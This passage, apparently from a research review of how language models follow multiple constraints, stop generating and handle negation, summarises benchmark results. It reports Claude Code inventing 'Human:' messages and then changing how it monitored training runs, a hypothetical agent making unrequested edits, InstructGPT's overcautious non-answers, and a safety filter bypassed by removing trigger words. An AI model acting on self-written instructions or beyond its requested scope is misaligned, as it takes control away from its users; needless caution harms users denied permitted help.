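- **Refusals.** GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed. A refusal breaks most of the constraints at once.
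- **Missing answer tags.** Models had to put their answer between two tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in fewer than half of its responses, and the program then scored its reasoning as part of the answer. When it did use the tags, it tended to satisfy everything.

The last case shows how much one model can affect the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 30.2% of constraints in prompts with eight. If it had always satisfied either all eight or none, it would have satisfied all eight in 30.2% of those prompts, contributing two percentage points to the average joint rate of the 15 models. No real model is quite so extreme, but several that tend to satisfy all or none could account for the rest of the gap.

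The best model's failures also bunch together. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of them, which would give a joint rate of 40% if its failures were independent. Its actual joint rate was at least 50%, and first fell below that at seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer. So the joint rate falls steeply as constraints are added, but much less steeply than multiplying the average rates would suggest.

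### Predicting success from the number alone

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, varied the number of instructions while keeping the task the same. Their ManyIFEval benchmark takes 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and gives each one 1 to 10 compatible instructions on things like keywords, length and punctuation. A companion benchmark, StyleMBPP, gives 500 programming problems up to six style rules each. As the number of instructions rose, all ten models they tested became less likely to satisfy the full set.

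The GPT-4o results that Kutomanov cites quite clearly separate the effect of having more chances to fail from the effect of following each instruction less reliably. GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time. If it had stayed that reliable when given ten, it would have followed them all in 54% of responses (0.94¹⁰). But its rate for each instruction fell to 85%, which implies that it would follow all ten in 20% of responses (0.85¹⁰). The observed rate was 21%. The extra chances to fail therefore explain the fall from 94% to 54%, and the lower reliability explains most of the rest. Multiplying the rates for each instruction predicts the observed result much better here than in Vasileva's averages, partly because only one model is involved.

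Harada and colleagues also tried to predict the joint rate without testing every combination of instructions. One method was a logistic regression with the number of instructions, n, as its only variable:

log(joint rate / (1 − joint rate)) = a + b × n

This predicted joint rates with an error of about 10%, even for combinations not in the data used to fit it. When fitted on up to nine instructions, it predicted the joint rate for ten with an average error of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. About 500 samples were enough for ManyIFEval and 300 for StyleMBPP.

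The number of instructions is evidently a good predictor even when the formula ignores their order. It is not necessarily the only cause, because a longer list also has later places and more rules that affect one another. In StyleMBPP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code within 79 characters in 97% of cases when this was the only rule, but in only 2% when there were five others. Position can hardly explain such a fall in a list of six rules. One of the other rules required a copy of the MIT licence notice, which contains long sentences, so the models may have broken the limit by leaving those sentences on one line.

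Benchmarks that use a language model as judge may make long lists of instructions look easier to follow than they are. When programs checked the responses on ManyIFEval, the share that followed every instruction fell from 57.4% with five instructions to 21.3% with ten. When GPT-4o judged the responses instead, the share fell only from 81.5% to 65.7%.

With much longer lists, the joint rate stops being informative. In a study by Eliav that Kutomanov reviews, five models had to follow between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every response broke at least one, regardless of how the rules were formatted or whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message. But a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of responses, if its failures were independent. A joint rate near zero could therefore come from a model that occasionally slips or from one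 that ignores half the list.

### Long prompts from real applications

The instructions in these tests are short and artificial. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 707 instructions that combine realistic user requests with prompts from 50 real agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as web search. They average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the longest has 15,630 words.

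OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest per-constraint rate, 59.8%, and the open model QwQ-32B had the highest joint rate, 27.2%. GPT-4o scored 58.5% per constraint, compared with 87.0% on IFEval, an older benchmark whose prompts contain one to three short instructions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

On this benchmark, multiplying average success rates greatly underestimates how often a model satisfies every constraint in a prompt. A model that satisfied each of 12 constraints 59.8% of the time, independently, would satisfy all of them in 0.2% of cases, but o1-mini's joint rate was 26.9%. One reason is that 11.9 is the average number of constraints per prompt, and prompts with few constraints are much easier to satisfy completely. Qi and colleagues also left out conditional constraints whose condition did not arise. Some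 prompts are probably also easier than others across all their constraints.

The kind of constraint made a large difference. The o1-mini model satisfied 59.8% of the constraints that the prompt stated plainly, 43.2% of those about using tools and 37.5% of those that applied only under a condition. Qi and colleagues also report that scores fell as instructions got longer. Longer prompts also differ in other ways, such as their subject and their tools, so we can't tell from this whether the length of the prompt, the number of constraints or their place was responsible. The results do suggest that the number of constraints in a real prompt is a poor guide to its difficulty.

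### Five thousand required words

Vasileva found that GPT-5.5 often failed with seven constraints, but another test found that it could handle thousands. In May 2026, Arize, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI systems, repeated the IFScale test with newer models. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that Arize first reran three of the original models on lists of up to 500 required words. Their accuracy was within three percentage points of the published figures for short lists and within about ten for 500 words, so the new test seems comparable with the old one.

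The newer models were perfect at 500 words, where the best model of 2025 had missed almost a third. Arize then had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words before it saw a clear decline:

- **GPT-5.5** included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.
- **Gemini 3.1 Pro** also did very well up to 5,000. With longer lists, it sometimes spent its whole output on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
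- **Claude Opus 4.7** included about half of 5,000 words.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro** began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half of 2,000.

These models included every word, so they showed no preference for the early ones at the list lengths where Jaroslawicz and colleagues had found primacy in 2025.

The exact figures for the longest lists deserve some caution. Arize ran the test itself and made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, including trial runs. Claude sometimes refused to answer because combinations of harmless words set off a safety filter, so Arize removed suspicious words and retried. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway through and wrote that it could not fit thousands of terms into a coherent report. But the improvement at 500 words is too large for these details to explain, and it appeared in models from several companies.

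The two studies use different measures, which explains some of the apparent conflict. A score of 99% on 5,000 words means that about 50 are missing, so the response would fail under Vasileva's joint measure. But the per-constraint rates differ too. On Vasileva's prompts with seven constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfied 83.8% of the constraints, well below 99%.

The constraints differ mainly in what they demand. A required word needs one suitable sentence, and nothing the model writes later can undo it. A sentence count applies to the whole response, so the model has to keep track of it to the end, and one extra sentence breaks it. Vasileva's results for different types of constraint fit this explanation. For each type, the table gives averages over all 15 models, first for prompts with only that constraint and then for prompts of every length.

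| Constraint | On its own | Across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include every word in a short list | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Make the first letters of the sentences spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

All six were easy on their own, so the later differences do not come from the models' basic ability. With each added constraint, the rate at which models followed constraints on structure fell by twice as large a share of its original value as the rate for constraints on words and letters. The type of constraint also affected which one the models gave up when two conflicted. When told to avoid a letter and also to include words that contain it, they usually included the words and almost always broke the ban on the letter.

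Arize acknowledges that its test measures whether models include named items and does not prove that they follow every kind of instruction in a long prompt, although the title of its write-up claims more. The results show that newer models can keep track of a great many separate items, but a prompt with seven rules about the shape of a text may still be harder than one with 500 required words.

### Separating the length of the list from the place in it

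Kutomanov's word-replacement test on GPT-4o mini comes closest to answering the question directly, because its statistical model estimates the effects of place and number separately.

At a fixed place, each doubling of the list lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43. A list of 65 to 128 rules therefore lowered the log-odds by about 2.8 compared with a single rule, while being in places 65 to 128 lowered them by 1.05. The late place alone would reduce a 95% success rate to 87%, the long list alone to about 54%, and both together to 29%. For this model, the number of rules mattered more than the place, although both had an effect in long lists. The negligible effect of the first eight places fits Vasileva's finding for lists of up to twelve.

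Other features of the task mattered even more than the number of rules. Given eight rules, GPT-4o mini made only about half of the replacements correctly when the text used just eight different words and every word needed replacing, but nearly all of them when the text was longer and used 64 different words. In the statistical model, replacing every word lowered success by about nine logits compared with rare replacements. Success also fell as the answer went on, and far enough into it, each doubling of the distance from the start lowered it by another 2.67 logits.

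GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text in about a third of the requests (995 of 2,958) and skipped lines, merged them or stopped early. Longer texts and more frequent replacements made this more likely, but the number of rules had no effect at a given length and frequency. The number of instructions doesn't measure how often the model has to apply each one or how much it has to write.

Kutomanov summarises the results as an "instruction capacity" of about 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct replacements, or 18 to 19 when every word needs replacing. The calculation starts from the log-odds under the easiest conditions, 18.8, and subtracts a penalty for the list's length and the sum of the penalties for each rule's place. The capacity is the number of rules at which the result reaches the threshold for 95%, which is not the same as the number at which success drops to 95%. At 37 rules, the length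 penalty is about 2.2 logits and the summed place penalties are about 11.

But a single replacement depends on only one rule, so only that rule's place in the list should lower its chance of success. On the same fitted curves, the last of 38 rules would lose about 2.8 logits in the easiest conditions, and it could lose nearly 14 before success fell to 95%. The capacity may be useful for comparing models tested in the same way, but it is not a limit on how many rules a user can give GPT-4o mini, and it is not direct evidence about newer models.

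### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested whether models fail because they don't organise the constraints before writing. Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each given a prompt that asked for a plan and one that allowed the same number of tokens but didn't ask for a plan. Planning made almost no difference. With each added constraint, the models kept 95.2% of their per-constraint rate with a plan and 94.8% without one. GPT-5.5's joint rate fell below 50% at seven constraints with a plan and eight without. Two of the three models always wrote the plan when asked, so ignoring the request can't fully explain why planning didn't help.

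Asking the models to check and revise their own answers worked slightly better. The joint rate rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus. GPT-5.5's joint rate fell below 50% at eight constraints instead of seven.

Vasileva also ran three models, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick, five times on each prompt and counted a success if any attempt satisfied every constraint. For Claude 4.6 Opus, this moved the 50% point from three constraints to five. If attempts were independent, a model with a 30% chance of success on each would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five, a gain of 53 percentage points. The largest observed gains were only 22 to 24 points, although the five responses almost always differed in wording. The models tended to fail the same prompts each time, so some combinations of constraints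 were consistently too hard for them. Extra attempts also help a user only if there is a way to tell which response succeeded.

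## Why do models carry on past the requested output?

A model that runs on may already have done everything the user wanted. In the ferry example, the third output opened with a perfect question, and the only problem was the 36 words after it. A model can stop at that point only if it has learned to predict where an answer ends.

### Stopping as a prediction

At each step, the end token is one of many tokens a model could generate next, and generating it does not in itself stop the model. In *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, padding tokens fill the remaining places after the end token, but a model could instead go on predicting text. The software therefore has to stop generation when the end token appears.

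Suppose that a model can stop only at the end of a sentence, and that it generates the end token there with the same probability, q, each time. The probability that it writes exactly n sentences is then:

P(n) = (1 − q)^(n − 1) × q

The average length is 1/q sentences. The table compares two models after a user has asked for a single sentence.

| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1.1 sentences | 10 sentences |
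| Chance of at least one extra sentence | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of more than 20 sentences | practically zero | 12% |

Greedy decoding makes the difference more extreme. With q = 0.9, the end token is always the most probable, so the model always stops after one sentence. With q = 0.1, some other token is probably more likely at each boundary, in which case the model never stops.

In a real model, q depends on the text so far. It should be high after a complete answer to a short question and low in the middle of a story, so the model has to learn where texts end as well as that they end.

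### What usually follows an answer

In quizzes and lists of frequently asked questions, another question usually follows each answer, so a base model gives the end token a low probability there. Computer code is similar, because one function usually follows another. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a benchmark for code generation, describes a model called InCoder that was given only the first line of a function named "mean". It wrote code for the mean, then the variance, the standard deviation and several other functions, and it could continue up to its limit of 2,048 tokens. This was a poor response because only one function was requested, even though it predicted well what a file of statistics code contains.

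Worked examples in a prompt can also encourage a model to run on. A Natural Instructions prompt gives a reason after each example output, then another example, so a model that continues the pattern will give its answer, add a reason and perhaps start a further example. This may explain some of GPT-3's redundant content, although Mishra and colleagues did not test it.

Crowdwork guidelines may also describe the next step of a larger job. In the example about damming a river, the instruction also explained how a given fact and a related fact combine to produce a third. It included a labelled example about pesticides, and GPT3-instruct's extra lines used similar labels. Mishra and colleagues link the extra output to long, single-paragraph instructions, but these may be more likely to mention follow-up tasks, which could be what prompts the model to continue.

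### A model with no training on the end token

The best causal evidence comes from a training bug at Baidu. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe training a model on a further 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell from 47.27 to 25.14 on the other, a set of hard reasoning questions called BBH.

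Li and colleagues read the outputs and found many correct answers followed by unrelated text. In one case, the correct answer "Yes." was followed directly by the address of a web forum and a heading about calculating expected returns. BBH mostly requires an exact match, so the scoring program counted such answers as wrong, and this looked like a loss of reasoning ability.

The researchers traced the problem to the training code. The data had end tokens in the right places between documents, but the code left them out of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The model received end tokens as input but was never trained to predict them. Li and colleagues then repeated the training with the same data and settings, but included the end token in the loss. The first row of the table covers the whole benchmark, while the others cover 5,545 questions with a fixed set of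 possible answers.

| | Before the extra training | Trained without end-token loss | Trained with end-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |
| Extracted response begins with the correct answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Extra text follows, when it does | 0.18% | 62.66% | 0.31% |
| Average length of the extra text, in characters | 0.01 | 394 | 0.02 |

The two versions found the correct answer almost equally often. On these questions, multiplying that rate by the share of answers without extra text gives 25.9% accuracy for the faulty version and 69.1% for the repaired one, which matches the reported scores. Running on therefore explains almost all of the difference. The result comes from one model, but the two training runs differed in only one way, so it is strong evidence that a model needs to learn directly where answers end.

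About 60% of the extra texts began with a special token that marked the start of a new web document in the training data. The model apparently still had some information about where a document should end, since it often started a new one there, but it had never learned to generate the token that separates documents.

The bug affected some benchmarks much more than others. After the repair, the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 32.32 to 42.07. But scores on 11 of the 15 benchmarks other than BBH changed by less than one point, and a developer who looked only at those 11 could easily have missed that the model no longer stopped properly.

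### How instruction tuning teaches a model to stop

Instruction tuning normally puts an end token after each response, so every training example also teaches the model where to stop. In the Baidu data, only about one token in a thousand was an end token. If the responses in a tuning dataset averaged 200 tokens, the proportion would be about one in 200, five times higher, and every end token would follow a complete response.

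Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses without the instructions that had prompted them. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons with a version trained on both instructions and responses, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the base model won 2.4%. The wording of the markers around each message hardly mattered, since the model trained on responses still won 41.8% when the letters A and B replaced the user and assistant labels. Much of what tuning teaches therefore seems to concern the form of a response, including its ending.

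They also tried to get a base model to follow instructions with no training at all. At each step, they multiplied the base model's probability for a token by a probability from three handwritten rules, and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

p(token) = p_base(token) × p_rules(token) / Z

The first rule raised the end token's score steadily as the response got longer. The second changed the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example lowering those of "I" and "should", which the base model often used to begin a refusal. The third penalised tokens that had already appeared in the response. The table shows how often the resulting model beat the instruction-tuned one.

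| Rules applied to Llama-2-7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| All except the rule for ending | 10.4% |
| All except the penalty for repetition | 14.3% |
| All except the 15 token changes | 16.3% |

The rule for ending mattered most. Without it, the model lost 14 of the 22 percentage points that the three rules had gained together. But the losses from removing each rule in turn add up to about 32 points, more than the whole gain, so the rules' effects must depend on one another. The comparison does not test the ending rule by itself, so it would be wrong to credit that rule alone with 14 points.

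Gradually raising the end token's score can shorten an output considerably. Suppose the model from the earlier example starts with q = 0.1, and each further sentence raises the log-odds of stopping by 0.5. The probability of stopping is 15% after the second sentence, 45% after the fifth and 91% after the tenth. The average length falls from 10 sentences to about 4. However, this rule depends only on length, so it can stop a model halfway through a good answer or let it continue after completing a short one.

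Models can also learn how to end answers from very narrow data. Hewitt and colleagues tuned one model only on solutions to school mathematics problems, and every solution ended with four hash signs and a number. The model answered many other kinds of questions sensibly, but it often ended those answers the same way. Learning an ending isn't enough, though. A model tuned on complete chess games answered almost everything with a chess game and won only 2.1% of comparisons.

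A model learns when to stop from its training texts, and what it learns may not suit other texts. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compares networks trained to predict the end token with networks trained without it, across three tasks. Those trained to predict it kept track of the length of their output, but in a way that did not carry over to sequences longer than those in training. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a study of image captioning, reviews evidence that translation systems sometimes stop too early, and that models trained on long captions may keep writing after they have covered everything relevant in the image. An instruction-tuned model may therefore run on because the responses in its training were longer than the user needs.

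### Evaluation settings that hide running on

Researchers often cut off extra text before they score an output, which can hide large differences between models. Mishra and colleagues used default settings with GPT-3 that stopped its output after 16 tokens or at two line breaks. Suppose every sentence is eight tokens long, so that 16 tokens leave room for two. The model with q = 0.9, which has a 90% chance of stopping after each sentence, will write 1.1 sentences on average, and the model with q = 0.1 will write 1.9. The second model's outputs would be nine times as long as the first's without the limit, but are less than twice as long with it. If two line breaks follow every sentence, both models will stop after one, and the results won't show which model is more likely to run on.

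Code benchmarks use more specific stop conditions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced both Codex and HumanEval. They cut off Codex's output as soon as it began a new line with one of five strings:

- `class`
- `def`
- `#`
- `if`
- `print`

The body of a Python function is indented, so an unindented line that begins with one of these strings usually starts something new. Chen and colleagues explain that without the stop strings, Codex would keep writing more functions or statements. MultiPL-E uses the same method for Python and different stop strings for other languages. The Python method still allows helper functions inside the requested one.

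*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) cuts the output after the function's closing brace in languages that use one. In Java and C#, the function also sits inside a class, which needs its own closing brace. The evaluation software adds that brace, because a model left to write it may start another function first. Extra functions should not change whether the requested one works, but they can use up the 256-token limit. If the program then breaks off in the middle of a line, it may fail to run even if it contains a correct function.

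These cuts are reasonable for testing whether a model can write a working function. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would have stopped by itself.

The practice continued in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), whose HumanEval prompt asks for Python code only and forbids explanations, tests, print statements and any text before or after the code. A script then removes any extra text, because the benchmark would otherwise mark the answer as a failure. The cleaned outputs don't show how common such additions were.

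### Endless output in recent models

Some recent models still fail to stop when a prompt is strange enough. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for outputs of at least 20,000 tokens (very roughly 15,000 words). Their prompts were 40-token strings generated from random numbers using a small model's vocabulary, rather than requests written by a person.

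For some models, very long outputs were too rare to measure by testing prompts at random. Eshra and colleagues therefore worked in stages. They tested 1,000 random prompts, kept the tenth with the longest outputs, and varied these to produce new prompts whose outputs were at least as long as the shortest one kept. They repeated this until enough outputs reached the target. Each completed stage stands for a probability of 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000:

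0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

The table gives the estimates for some of the models, all with prompts from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model | Estimated share of prompts leading to at least 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
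| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning setting | 0.03% |

Eshra and colleagues stress that these are not rates for ordinary use. The figures depend heavily on how the prompts were built. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B reached 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary but only 0.93% of those built from Qwen's. A safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude, which presumably lowered Claude's figure. The researchers compared their method with plain random sampling in only four cases, so the smallest estimates are the least certain.

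In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used all the tokens, so the user would have received no text. Some models wrote that they were confused, stuck or repeating themselves, and then continued. Many, but not all, of the long outputs were loops. With prompts from another small model, Qwen3.8-27B passed 20,000 tokens in 8.6% of cases, but its output was almost entirely repetitive in fewer than 0.1%.

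Since these prompts contain no clear task, the experiment measures failure to end, not failure to stop after a finished answer. Reasoning models, which have to predict one ending for the reasoning and another for the answer, can also fail to end on ordinary problems. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) includes a geometry problem on which R1-Distill-14B closed its reasoning and then used 8,192 tokens, its full limit, on the answer without giving a final result. With an intervention tested in the paper, it gave the correct result in 24 tokens, but in other cases the intervention made the answer grow to the limit. Some of the longest answers contained real reasoning, while others repeated "Wait, let me continue".

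### Invented user messages

In a chat, a message from the user normally follows a finished reply. A chat model should generate the end token after its reply, and the software then waits for a real person to write. But the model can also write the user's message. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) deliberately prompts this by putting the marker for a user message after a reply, and tests whether the model's continuation is a plausible reaction to that reply.

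In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, people report that this Gemini model wrote the user's next prompt after its own answer, without being asked. One output ended with a message congratulating the model on its correct use of the context. Another user told the model to write only its own responses and not to simulate the user's prompts, which helped somewhat.

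An unfinished prompt can have a similar effect. *What Claude saw below* describes a trick that spread on Reddit of sending Claude only the words "see the below —". Claude's first reply pointed out that nothing had arrived. When the writer asked for new replies to the same prompt, one contained an invented request to rewrite a story about a duck, followed by a made-up dialogue between the writer and Claude. The prompt implies that more text is coming, and a model trained to continue text could invent that text. This could happen without a leak of other users' prompts, which some people on Reddit suspected.

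Invented messages have greater consequences when a model can act. Claude Code is a version of Claude that writes and runs software as an agent. Young, a co-founder of the AI company Geodesic Research, reports in *Edward James Young's Shortform* that Claude Code sometimes sent itself messages beginning with "Human:" while it was checking on training runs in a loop, with no person writing to it between checks. According to Young, some of these messages asked for a change in how Claude Code monitored the runs, and it then made the change. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, similarly reports that Claude gave itself instructions and then treated them as the user's.

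The cause is uncertain. One reply to Young's post suggests that Claude continued as if writing the user's part because something went wrong with the markers that separate messages, and notes that base models often do this when a conversation has no markers. The software around the model might instead have mislabelled a message. A record of the exact tokens the model received and generated could settle the question. If the word "Human" was ordinary text and not a special marker, a stop condition that checks only for the marker would have missed it.

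These are reports from individual users. They show that chat models and agents sometimes invent user messages, but give no rate.

### When an agent does more than the user asked

An agent usually works in a loop. The model writes a message that requests an action, such as editing a file, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The loop ends when the model writes a message that requests no action. The model therefore has to end both each message and the whole job at the right point, and it can get either one wrong.

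In Young's case, Claude Code made an unwanted change because it followed an instruction it had written itself. This is close to the original failure of "doing the next task", except that the extra text led to an action.

A model that ends its text correctly can still do unrequested work because it misjudges how much the user wanted. For example, an agent asked to fix one failing test might fix it, then rename several functions, update the documentation and write a clear final report. It ends every message where it should and doesn't invent a user's reply. The misjudgment may come from training that rewarded thorough work.

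A model that misjudges the scope of a task can be hard to tell apart from one that hasn't learned to stop, because both continue after the requested work is complete. One useful check is to make the request more explicit, for example by telling the agent to change only the test and then stop. If it now stops reliably, it can end a job and had probably misjudged the scope. A clearer request would probably have helped the faulty Baidu model much less, since its training had never taught it to generate the end token. The check isn't perfect, since such an instruction only partly worked with Gemini.

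The content of the addition also helps explain why the model made it. A forum page about expected returns is unrelated to a yes-or-no question, so misjudging the user's wishes can't explain it. Updated documentation is related to a code change, and some users would want it. GPT3-instruct's extra facts about pollution are less clear, since they could be a continuation of the pattern in the prompt or an attempt at a larger task that the instruction described.

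Better training on endings, or a suitable stop condition, can prevent a model from writing the user's next message. Neither can determine whether the user wanted the documentation updated, which depends on the request and sometimes requires asking the user. Stopping in time matters more for agents, because software can delete unwanted text before anyone reads it, but deleting text won't undo a change an agent has already made to a file or a monitoring schedule.

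## Has instruction training removed the other failures in the catalogue?

The 2021 catalogue also lists failures with negation, distracting input, unusual tasks, output formats and tasks with several steps. GPT3-instruct still had these failures after its early instruction training, but OpenAI released the full InstructGPT models later, in 2022, and developers have since trained models on far more than demonstrations of good answers.

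### What InstructGPT improved

Ouyang and colleagues asked paid labelers whether each output attempted the right task and whether it followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both. The paper charts these rates without printing the values and averages them over three model sizes, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

Ouyang and colleagues chose prompts to illustrate the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but they did not select the best outputs. One prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Another prompt was a question about the purpose of a list in a piece of code. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation, though not a fully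 correct one.

Part of the gap came from how people prompted GPT-3. When GPT-3 was given carefully chosen examples, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons instead of 85%. OpenAI says the extra training, which used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. That fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a base model can match answers to requests long before it can write good ones.

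The content of the training also matters. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic tasks with instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. Academic collections contain many classification and question-answering tasks, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

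InstructGPT still had trouble with instructions that contained several constraints or asked for an exact number of sentences. Its answers had also become too cautious. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because labelers had rewarded cautious answers, as their guidelines told them to.

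### Why wrong examples differ from prohibitions

In the Natural Instructions study, Mishra and colleagues removed negative examples, which show outputs the model should not produce, from the full instruction and kept everything else. GPT-3's average ROUGE-L score rose from 24 to 44. For BART, which they had trained on other tasks in the same format, the score rose only from 32 to 35.

This doesn't show that GPT-3 can't handle negation, because a negative example is different from a negated instruction. In the event-duration task, the negative example about homework contains a question that the sentence already answers. It has the same layout in the prompt as a good example, and only a label and a short reason mark it as wrong, so a model that continues patterns may imitate it.

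A negated instruction, such as "do not ask questions whose answer is in the sentence", gives the model no bad question to imitate, but the model can still fail to apply the "not". Mishra and colleagues kept such prohibitions in the prompt when they removed the negative examples, so the 20-point gain shows that bad examples hurt GPT-3 but doesn't measure the effect of negated instructions. Removing the examples also shortened the prompt, which may account for some of the gain.

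BART's small loss suggests that training can teach a model to handle negative examples, or at least to ignore them. People seem to find negative examples useful. In a survey by Mishra and colleagues, annotators listed them among the helpful parts of the instructions for writing questions, because they showed the common mistakes.

### Telling a model what not to write

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested the simplest kind of prohibition on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Each of 2,500 prompts had one obvious single-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". Rana first measured the probability of that word without any ban, then added an instruction not to use it and had the model answer each prompt 16 times.

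| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that contained the word despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The fitted curve, with P₀ as the word's probability without the ban, is:

violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

This gives a rate of about 5% for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. The ban clearly helps, cutting the rate for the most natural words from over 80% to 44%, but it still fails most often on those words, which are the ones a user most needs it to block.

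Naming a forbidden word can also make it more probable, though this is unusual. It happened in about 16% of all the prompts, including 27% of those where the model's most probable answer broke the ban and 13% of those where it didn't. In another 40% of the failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than ten percentage points, but not by enough to prevent the failure.

To find where the ban takes effect, Rana replaced the model's internal values at the point of answering with values from a run without the ban. Replacing them in the first 18 of the 28 layers changed almost nothing. In prompts where the ban had worked, replacing them in the last two layers raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points. In prompts where the ban had failed, the same replacement lowered the probability, so the values in those late layers had favoured the forbidden word more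 with the ban than without it.

The test is harsher than most real prohibitions because the model had to answer in exactly one word, and the ban removed the only good one. A model that writes "Paris" may be breaking the ban to answer correctly, so the failure may reflect a conflict between two instructions as much as a problem with "not". Models do far better when a text leaves room for alternatives. In Vasileva's tests, the average model had almost no trouble with a ban on a single word when it was given on its own.

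Instructions that ban a letter are harder to follow. Vasileva sorted the failures by what went wrong, and the table gives the counts for some of the models. DeepSeek's total also includes 29 cases caused by how the program treated capital letters.

| Model | Text broke the ban | Model restated the rule, using the letter | Model refused, using the letter | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 566 | 30 | 3 | 628 |
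| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 235 | 52 | 1 | 288 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 156 | 32 | 1 | 189 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 72 | 46 | 28 | 146 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 0 | 443 | 493 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 58 |

GPT-5.2 had nearly as many failures in total as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but most of them were refusals that happened to contain the banned letter. GPT-5.5 tried to obey and broke the ban in only eight cases. The third column shows a minor failure in modern models that resembles copying the instruction, where a model breaks the ban by announcing that it will avoid the letter "e".

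Training helps models follow negated instructions if it includes examples of negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises earlier tests of GPT-3 and similar models. In those tests, larger models were no better at negation and sometimes worse, and only instruction training eased the problem. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using models that turn camera images and written commands into a robot's movements. Three models trained only on positive commands followed 1%, 15% and 3% of negated ones. After training on demonstrations of negated commands, they followed 69%, 71% and 89%.

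For ordinary prohibitions, then, the failure is much reduced in the best models. It remains easy to provoke by forbidding the most natural answer.

### The pull of the familiar task

In two of the catalogue's failures, GPT3-instruct did a more common task than the one it was given. When asked to write an incorrect answer about the US capital, it gave Washington, DC. In reading tasks where the answer had to come from the passage, it tended to answer from general knowledge.

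In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) test something very close to the first case. They take a question that a model answers correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and add "not". Any city other than Madrid is then a correct answer. They built over 100,000 such examples from six existing datasets, including questions about images and logic puzzles.

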